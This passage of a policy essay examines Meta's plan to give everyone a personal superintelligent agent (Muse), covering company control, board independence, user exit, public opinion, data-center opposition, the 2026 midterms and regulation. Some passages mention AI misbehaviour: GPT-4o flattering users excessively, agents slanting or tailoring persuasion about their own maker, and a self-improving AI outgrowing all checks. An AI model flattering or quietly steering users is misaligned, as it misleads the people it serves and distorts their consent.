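2. If a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if AI controlled itself, everyone else would be worse off.
3. If everyone has superintelligence, people and institutions with competing interests will keep one another in check.
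4. Therefore the safest course is to deliver it to everyone, as a personal agent.

One of his examples is computer security. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses, and systems would be safer than they are today. By this reasoning, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

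Few critics dispute that concentration of power is dangerous. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic calls such concentration terrifying. But he objects to treating safety as a question of who has power, because developers can't yet reliably control the systems. He also thinks Zuckerberg has no answer to harms that people can't learn from and then fix, such as an engineered pandemic.

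The claim that people will check one another depends on defense keeping up with attack. Zuckerberg expects it to, since defenders will have more computing power than criminals. But Daly points out in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything. Zuckerberg's expectation is more plausible for software, where a fix can reach a billion phones within days, than for disease, where a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

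### Access without control

Even if widely distributed superintelligence would keep people safe, Meta's plan may not distribute power over the system itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's goal. But in a response described by Shimabukuro (2026), he argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. He compares the plan to "home ownership in a company town", where a family can own its house and still depend on one employer for nearly everything else.

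Suppose Nora wants to sue Meta because Muse got a payment wrong, and her superintelligent lawyer is also Muse. Zuckerberg's courtroom example assumes that each side's lawyer works only for that side, but Meta trained Nora's lawyer, runs it, and could update it during the case. Meta might not misuse that control, but a human law firm with the same conflict of interest would have to turn her away.

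Dependence on one company also makes users less able to check one another. A billion agents running on the same model share its blind spots, and a single update can change them all. Zuckerberg partly concedes this when he writes that the balance would be better with several laboratories whose models have different values.

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two scholars in Singapore, argue in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* that distributing AI could increase Meta's power as well as its users'. They recall that Zuckerberg defended subsidized Facebook access in developing countries on similar grounds in 2015, and they think Facebook gained the most from the scheme.

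Zuckerberg thinks an AI that worked on its own efficiency could conceivably get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If nobody else made the same gain, a system with 1% of the world's computing power would have more intelligence than all the rest combined (1 × 100 against 99), and billions of personal agents could not keep it in check.

His solution is for Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting a significant majority of that capacity to individuals' goals. The plan's safety would then depend on how a few companies divide their computing power. Users would have no way to see or enforce that division.

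Daly also says the argument presents a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. His alternatives include independent audits, liability for harm, regulation of high-risk uses and public funding for research. None of these requires a single central AI, and most would constrain Meta. Another option, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed to Fortune (2026), is to pause advanced AI while developers build controllable tools.

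Zuckerberg allows some outside checks. He proposes that laboratories give the government early versions of their models so that it can strengthen critical systems before release. But he opposes almost anything that would delay a release, which rules out the pause and possibly some kinds of audit. His argument is a good reason to prefer wide access over a monopoly, but it doesn't show that wide access requires company control.

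### Competition and open models

Meta's defenders can reply that the company's control has limits, most obviously competition. Zuckerberg said on 15 September that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).

Competition restrains companies on matters customers notice. Americans value access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally, so a company that annoys its users can lose them. That may be why OpenAI cancelled its planned cut to subscribers' allowances within a month. Competition does much less to limit companies' control over the agents, because rival agents also run on their makers' computers, and switching only changes which company has control. Liability has a similar gap, because people don't sue over a $15 overcharge they never discover.

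Open models go further, because they let people leave company control altogether. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Few people will run an agent at home, but another company could build one on these weights and sell it on better terms. This possibility puts some pressure on Meta even if its users never download anything.

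However, Zuckerberg writes that people always want the most advanced models and that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. If he is right, an open model that is even slightly behind will be a poor substitute for most people. Meta also decides which models to open. It had stopped releasing open models for a while before August, and it could stop again.

### How independent Meta's board is

Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. His remedy is to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But he also acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled".

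He owns about 13.4% of Meta and holds about 60.6% of the votes, Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports. The gap comes from a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. If all his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, his share of the votes would be

(13.4 × 10) ÷ (13.4 × 10 + 86.6) ≈ 61%.

On the same assumption, anyone with just over 9% of the company could outvote all other owners. Zuckerberg can therefore elect every director, including those who are supposed to check his decisions.

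Meta used this voting structure in October to create a new class of non-voting shares, which lets it raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's control. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) explains that holding companies linked to him, with 56.1% of the votes, had approved the change in writing. Meta needed no other shareholder's approval and held no meeting, and the people who own most of the company learned of the decision after it had been made.

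Three of the directors, however, formed a committee to negotiate with Zuckerberg, and at one point they discussed resigning. According to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026), he had asked in August for 20 new shares for every existing one, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". He settled for one new share per existing share, with more to follow if the share price reaches very high targets.

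Some investors think that was still too generous. They sued on 27 October, alleging that Zuckerberg had "bullied" the committee and that its members were not independent of him. Gerut notes that one of the three had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it wouldn't impair his judgment. No court has ruled on the investors' claims yet. Even if the directors did resist him, they did so over money, which shareholders can sue about. A user who thinks a model is unsafe has no comparable claim on the board.

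The board's new power also covers very little of what a company controls. It applies to the release of models, so a director could block a dangerous one, but it doesn't cover an agent's price, its default settings, or a decision to withdraw it.

A White House accord of 29 September adds a little outside scrutiny. Meta and five other companies promised to hire independent auditors and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg helped shape the accord.

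In 2020 Meta launched the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta has responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). But a response can be a refusal, and Meta keeps the largest decisions for itself. When it ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025, the board learned of the decision too late to influence it and later criticized the company for acting hastily.

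### What a dissatisfied user can do

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people have two main ways to respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to demand improvements. Similarly, if the users who care most about control move to open models, Meta could receive fewer complaints and mistake that for acceptance.

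The protests over GPT-4o are the best test so far of how much users can influence a company by protesting. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many people liked the older model for its warmth. Users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers. He later said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it retired GPT-4o.

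OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February. Thousands of people signed petitions, but this time the company did not give way. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because most users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. If about one user in twenty paid, the share among users who could choose it was closer to 2%.

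Protest therefore worked when many paying customers were angry at once and OpenAI could easily satisfy them, but failed when fewer people cared and the company had made up its mind. Switching to a competitor didn't help the remaining protesters, because no competitor could sell them GPT-4o. If OpenAI had released the model's weights, somebody else could have kept it running.

The users who protested objected to the company's power to take the assistant away because they had accepted it more fully than almost anyone. Their protest is direct evidence that people can accept an agent without accepting a company's control of it. They were a small minority, though, and most people seem to have moved to the new model without complaint.

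Meta has also given its users formal ways to comment on its decisions. From 2009, Facebook let them vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if more than 30% of active users took part. In November 2012, the company proposed to end these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal in December and 88% opposed it, but Facebook had a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted, and the company ended the votes. Meta's *Governance Innovation* describes the Community Forums that the company has piloted instead since 2022, which are organized public discussions of major technology issues. People can say more in these discussions than in a vote, but Meta is not obliged to act on what they say.

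### The cost of taking an agent's memory elsewhere

A chatbot is easy to leave, but an agent becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. After two years, Nora's agent knows which emails she ignores, how she likes to travel and what she has promised her sister. If she switched, the new agent would have to learn all this, and she would have to reconnect her accounts and decide again what it may do without asking her.

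Suppose that moving would cost her 20 hours, which she values at $15 each, or $300 in total. If she thinks two years ahead, she will switch only if the rival is better by more than

$300 ÷ 24 months = $12.50 a month.

Her current company can therefore raise its price or let its service decline by almost that much without losing her, even if the rival was just as good at first. If she could move the agent's memory in four hours, the cost of switching would fall to $60, and the company's leeway would fall to $2.50 a month.

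Rivals have an incentive to make switching easier for users. In March 2026, Anthropic began offering a tool that gets another company's chatbot to write out the information it holds about its user, so that the user can paste the result into Claude. Muse users can already read many of the files where their agent keeps notes. But a written summary may miss habits that an agent has picked up from thousands of small corrections. European law gives people the right to transfer the data they gave one company to another, though regulators don't read it as covering what the first company inferred about them.

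The old company may also keep a user's data after they leave. And the option to leave doesn't help bystanders like Priya, because she has no subscription to cancel and her complaints don't threaten any revenue.

### Whom the public would put in charge

The most direct survey evidence comes from *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, surveyed a nationally representative panel of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10, and 78% chose 6 or higher. The question named the US government and nonprofits as examples of such an entity, which may have made the idea sound more reassuring.

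They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents could choose one of seven answers, in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

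Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is probably right for many respondents. But people who considered every option and trusted none of them could also have chosen it, and the survey can't separate the two groups. The preference for partnerships fits poorly with Meta's plan, in which a private firm operates the AI. It doesn't rule out a role for companies, though, since a public-private partnership would include them.

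A statistical model in the study shows who was more willing to choose private firms. The table shows how each factor changes the odds of choosing each answer over "none of the above", with the other factors held constant. A value of 2 means the odds double.

| Comparison | Private firms | Multinational partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point for the importance of monitoring | 0.91 | 1.23 |
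| Men compared with women | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Millennials compared with Generation Z | 7.8 | no significant difference |
| Baby boomers and older compared with Generation Z | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The larger multiples are rough because the 2,000 people were spread over seven answers. Still, the youngest adults were the least willing to have private firms run advanced AI, which matches their low trust in businesses to use it responsibly. People who cared more about monitoring were also less likely to choose private firms.

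Other surveys support this. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI in the public's interest. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military, and the least in Facebook, where the Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken a few months earlier. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, found that 88% of respondents thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

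These answers suggest that most people want somebody outside the company to have a say, but they don't agree on who. American distrust of the government makes agreement harder. A company can then keep control for a long time because no alternative has majority support. People who chose "none of the above" didn't choose the company either, so this would be a weak form of acceptance.

### What acceptance is worth

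Whether people accept company control is a different question from whether they should. Behnam Taebi, a philosopher of technology, calls the first social acceptance and the second ethical acceptability in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017). GPT-4o shows how the two can differ. Its users loved it, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made it flatter them excessively, and families later sued over harm they blamed on the model. OpenAI may therefore have been right to retire it against the wishes of the people who used it most, though one can still object that only OpenAI had a say.

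Acceptance is normally some evidence of acceptability, because people know a lot about what is good for them. It is weaker evidence when the thing they accept has helped to form their opinion. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly about governments in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published posthumously in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the power itself produced that acceptance. He was thinking of coercion, and a personal agent doesn't coerce anyone. But Nora may ask her agent, which runs on a model Meta trained, whether she should worry about Meta, whether a rival is better, or whether to give the agent access to her bank account.

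Chatbots can change people's political opinions by openly arguing with them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A company makes both choices for its agent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

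People might worry more about an agent that influences them without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set to favor one side. These people leaned towards that side in their posts and in a survey afterwards, and many didn't notice the assistant's slant.

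That was one short writing task, so it can't show whether such an effect lasts or grows over months. A company that secretly slanted its agent would also risk a scandal. But an agent has many chances to talk about itself, such as when it asks for access to another account.

Meta wouldn't need to hide anything on those occasions. When Nora asks whether it is safe to connect her bank account, she is openly asking an interested party to make its case, as customers do when they question a salesperson. But a salesperson hasn't read her email or made notes on which kinds of prompting work on her, as Muse is instructed to do. Tailoring arguments to each person made them little more persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments, but those models had much less personal information.

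An agent can persuade people without deceiving them. If it gives Nora an accurate account of the risks and she decides she can live with them, her acceptance is worth as much as if a friend had explained them. A test that fits Williams's idea is whether she would still accept the arrangement after learning how Meta had trained the agent to answer. Outsiders could check part of this by asking Muse and its rivals the same questions about Meta thousands of times and comparing the answers.

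Without such checks, surveys of users will become harder to interpret. If a pollster asks Nora in 2030 whether she is content with Meta's control, her answer will partly reflect what Muse has told her about it. People who have never used an agent could answer more independently, but they would know less about living with one.

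## Opposition outside the market: protest, courts, regulators and elections

The people who object most to personal agents may never use one. A man who lives across the road from a proposed data center has no subscription to cancel, but he can vote, sue or speak at the planning meeting. The fifth premise is that objectors like him will either change their minds or be unable to stop the plan. Many Americans tried to stop it in 2026, so there is already a good deal of evidence on whether they can.

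### Why a minority can be enough

Objectors' chances depend partly on how many permissions a company needs. Suppose five separate bodies must all approve an agent, and each has a 90% chance of saying yes. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Now suppose the company needs a site for one data center and five towns could host it, each with only a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five friendly regulators can therefore be a bigger obstacle than five doubtful towns, if the company can't go around any of them. (The sums treat each decision as independent. Towns copy their neighbors, so the true chance of five refusals is higher than 3%.)

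How strongly people feel also matters. In a town of 10,000 voters, 6,000 might use an agent and mildly welcome the data center, while 500 live near the site and would vote against any council member who supported it. If council members usually win by 300 votes, they will listen to the 500. Even one injured user with a good case can cost a company a great deal by suing.

### Data centers

Meta says it is building capacity for more than a billion Muse users, and that capacity needs physical sites. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address."

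Virginia has hundreds of data centers clustered outside Washington, and has had longer to get used to them than almost anywhere else. The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School polled the state's registered voters in March 2023 and again in March 2026. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reported how far opinion had moved.

| Virginia voters | 2023 | 2026 |
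|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with a new data center in their community | 69% | 35% |
| The same, Democrats only | 72% | 28% |
| Favor tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs | 61% | 37% |

The Washington Post-Schar School poll of 2023 had 1,002 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The 2026 poll had 1,101 respondents and a margin of 3.4 points. Chance could explain a change of about √(3² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.5 points between the two polls, but the actual change was 34 points.

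57% of voters blamed data centers for higher energy bills and 59% for damage to the local environment, though 56% agreed that they create jobs. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling in which Americans seemed to care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices, so bills may not be the main reason for opposition.

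The Virginia results count against Zuckerberg's idea that places where Meta invests for the long term become more supportive. Loudoun County, the center of the industry, has cut its property tax rate by 30% over the past decade with the help of data center revenue, yet only a quarter of its voters think data centers have had a good effect on that rate. Better publicity might help a little, but Zhang and Siddiki's *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* also describes people in northern Virginia who have lived beside data centers for years and resist new ones.

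In April 2026 the supervisors of Prince William County, also in northern Virginia, stopped defending in court the zoning changes for a data center campus of up to 37 buildings beside the Manassas battlefield. Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses* describes the campus as potentially one of the largest data center developments in the country, if not the world. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted nearly 400 local opposition groups across the country, twice as many as a year earlier. It also found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

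That sum is about what Meta would spend in 15 months at its second-quarter 2026 rate of investment. But the count groups a project delayed by six months with one that was cancelled, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. Halper's team notes that construction in Virginia is still booming. For now, local opposition mostly makes data centers slower and more expensive to build.

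Many of the opponents use AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. If 49% use chatbots, then at least 21% of adults both use chatbots and oppose a local data center, which is more than two in five chatbot users. Young people are especially likely to do both. The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reports that opposition reached eight in ten among the youngest likely voters, who belong to the generation that uses chatbots most.

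Some of this opposition is the usual reluctance to live next to anything large, but AI data centers face more of it than other large buildings do. *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026) covers a poll by the real estate company Redfin in which 53% opposed having an AI data center nearby.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections for Congress, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centers and other large developments.

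Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists towns that banned data centers outright, such as Granville and Urbana, and others that banned those using more than 25 megawatts, including Sunbury and Defiance. Several of the Ohio measures passed with over 70% of the vote. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, which gives objectors a new chance to block each large project.

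Ballot measures are unusually good evidence because people vote on one question and the result is usually binding. But the 41 places weren't typical, since measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Supporters of data centers would probably do better in a national vote, though they might still lose. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

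The bans also came too late for some projects. Granville and Sunbury are a short drive from New Albany, where Meta is already building Prometheus, a giant cluster of AI computers, and a vote in Granville can't remove it.

### What AI did to the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping to shape key races. That anger may have helped the Democrats, but they had other advantages. A month earlier, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, had found President Trump's approval at 30% and the Democrats 8 points ahead among registered voters. Of those voters, 84% called the economy very important to their vote.

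How much AI appears to matter to voters depends on how pollsters ask. When AP-NORC let people name several important issues, 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI came last on the firm's list of what had driven people's votes, at 1%.

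These results are consistent if many people care about AI but few would change their vote over it. When 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 2 points, which is enough to change the result only in a close race.

Politicians can still have good reason to act. In the survey by Kiley and colleagues, 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who support building data centers in their area, and only 8% liked them. Even among Republicans, the split was 44% to 14%. A governor therefore risks little by opposing a project, even if voters rank AI low among their concerns. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as election day approached. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had demanded a temporary ban.

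Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses in data center construction, but cautions that a single issue rarely decides statewide campaigns. In Georgia, Democrats won a majority on the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996, after data centers' effect on utility bills had become a leading issue in earlier races for its seats. The new majority may matter as much as the governors, because a developer who moves to another county in Georgia still depends on the state's decisions about power.

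### The industry's money

The AI industry also tried to choose who would regulate it, largely through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both the cryptocurrency and AI industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

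Even that smaller sum did not all support the same policies. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

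Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier winner. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

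The AI industry's $80 million did not protect the candidates it backed, but the results don't show that voters punished them for taking the money. Most of the Republicans in close races whom either network supported lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation. It was a bad year for Republicans, so party explains these losses better than AI does. In one Colorado seat, a Democrat backed by the pro-regulation side beat the sitting Republican.

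### Congress and the president

A national law would be much harder for companies to avoid than a town's ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the ban would reach products people already use. If the bill became law and courts read it broadly, Meta could not offer anyone personal superintelligence, even if its users wanted it.

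The bill is unlikely to become law before 2029. Trump, who wants companies to police themselves, could veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. Casar has said that a ban only on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban might attract more support, though it would face the same veto. It would still matter to Meta, because Zuckerberg expects leading laboratories to keep pace with one another in self-improvement.

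The new majority can use congressional committees to demand documents and testimony without the president's approval. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will need to "plant new forests" for the paper. An inquiry can uncover overcharging that users don't notice, though it can't ban a product.

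The federal government has mostly helped the industry. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, and that December he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration has less power over zoning, which towns and counties control.

Like Zuckerberg, opponents of a ban argue that slowing American companies would let foreign ones take the lead. This is a serious argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against rules on how an agent treats its users. A law that made Muse's private mode the default would leave Meta with less training data, but it probably wouldn't help a Chinese laboratory much. Many Americans also seem willing to accept some delay. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, though support might have been lower if the question had mentioned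 China.

State legislatures are more active, but they change less than their output suggests. Of 238 state bills on data centers in 2025, 40 passed. In July 2026, 72% of Virginia's registered voters opposed the sales tax exemption for data centers, according to the VCU Wilder School (2026). Instead of ending the exemption, the state's budget introduced a tax on data centers' energy use, expected to raise about $600 million a year. Augusta Free Press complained that this is small compared with the $1.9 billion a year owners receive in tax breaks. After paying the new tax, owners would keep more than two-thirds of that benefit.

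### Regulators and courts

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

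The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new law. That power suits personal agents well, because much of what users are asked to trust is company promises, such as promises about what an agent will forget. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has announced no penalty or order so far. Even a large penalty need not do a company lasting harm, as Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 showed.

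European regulators have had more visible effects on Meta's AI. In June 2024, after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts and held back Meta AI in Europe. It released a limited version of the assistant there in March 2025 and began the training that May, after adding clearer notices and an easier objection form. The regulator won these changes and a delay of about a year, but Meta still used the public posts of everyone who didn't fill out the form.

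Competition authorities have intervened over which companies may offer an assistant inside WhatsApp. In late 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep rival general-purpose chatbots off the app. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that December, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In March 2026 Meta offered to let rivals back in across Europe for a year, for a fee. Access to rivals may matter more to users than the privacy changes, since they could switch to another agent without leaving the app where their friends are.

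Muse still launched in the European Union, three months after the United States. Regulation may explain some of the delay, but companies often release products in one country at a time.

Lawsuits have forced a larger change to a product. In its August settlement, Meta accepted a default two-hour limit for teenagers, which cuts into the time it sells to advertisers. But the settlement came more than 20 years after Facebook launched. Courts usually act after people have been harmed and can show who harmed them. Harm and its cause are harder to show when users can't recognize an agent's mistakes.

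### Boycotts and bans on glasses

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company so far, began in early 2026. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after the government had broken with Anthropic over limits on military use. Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Organizers said more than 1.5 million people had taken part, although they counted people who had only shared a message about the boycott.

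Pew's 44% means that about 119 million American adults use ChatGPT. Even if all 1.5 million participants had been Americans who quit for good, they would have made up only 1.3% of those users. OpenAI nonetheless revised the agreement within days, adding limits on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed it. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave in to sudden anger on a point it could easily concede. Many of those who left switched to Claude, which is also controlled by a company, and it rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

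Bans on camera glasses apply to particular places and occasions. In January 2026 the US Air Force barred its members from wearing glasses with cameras or AI features while in uniform. When Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles courtroom the following month, the judge threatened to hold anyone who recorded with such glasses in contempt. These rules protect bystanders better than an indicator light does, but they have not visibly hurt sales. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as in the previous two years combined.

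That is still a small fraction of the number of smartphone users. Zuckerberg expects glasses to become the main computing device, which would require people to wear them almost everywhere. Bans in courts, exam rooms and workplaces could prevent that even if the glasses remain popular with their owners.

### Where companies have given way

Protest has had almost no visible effect on adoption. Chatbot use kept growing while the number of groups fighting data centers doubled, and Muse gained most of its first 10 million users in the weeks before the midterms.

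This opposition has had more effect on how companies behave. Local opponents have done the most to change where and how fast companies build, and Meta now offers money to the towns it needs. Courts and European regulators have changed defaults, notices and access for rivals. The election results have so far mainly changed the industry's political methods. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs were already changing their tactics before the vote, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

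Protest, courts, regulators and elections have not yet made a company give up control of an agent it runs. The Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models in June, but no public campaign prompted this. The withdrawal showed that the federal government can cut off an agent almost overnight, and the next presidential election is in 2028.

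## Whether people come round to technologies they first opposed

Objectors who can't stop personal agents might still come to like them. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg finds support for this in history, arguing that people feared being left behind by every great advance and ended up better off each time. Before the industrial revolution, he writes, 90% of people farmed to survive, and technology then freed most of them to do other things. He adds that towns that brought in railroads, highways, electricity and broadband became centers of business and research.

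Such long-run gains don't show that the objectors changed their minds. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. A hand weaver who opposed the power loom in 1812 could have died 30 years later, poorer and still opposed to it, even if his great-grandchildren lived much better. A company that wants acceptance within a few years needs the people who object now to change their minds.

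### The technologies that dropped out

People who look back at technologies that once met opposition mostly find the ones that succeeded. Suppose the public at first opposed ten inventions, of which six succeeded and four were banned or abandoned. Someone who looked only at the inventions still in use might conclude that opposition always fades, even though it faded in only six of the ten cases.

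Cloned meat is one technology that European shoppers never had the chance to get used to. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, found that only 18% of EU citizens supported cloning animals for food. The European Parliament voted overwhelmingly for a ban.

Living with a technology doesn't always make people more willing to accept it. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to the sonic booms. The share who said they could live with eight booms a day fell to 73% during the tests. In 1973 the government banned civilian supersonic flights over land.

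Sometimes the objectors gave way and turned out to have been right. Several American cities and states banned leaded gasoline after it killed refinery workers in 1924, then lifted the bans when a federal committee found no good reason for them. Drivers used it for decades, and the United States finished phasing it out for cars only in 1996, long after researchers had shown that lead damages children's brains.

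### Where opposition faded

Zuckerberg has seen opposition fade at his own company. Facebook launched its News Feed late on 5 September 2006, when it had about 10 million users. The feed gathered every friend's changes on one page, whereas people previously had to visit a friend's profile to see what was new. Time reported that one protest group had more than 745,000 members by that Friday. The feed helped the group grow by showing people when their friends joined it. Ruchi Sanghvi, who worked on the feed, later recalled that about 10% of users threatened to leave or boycott the site (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*).

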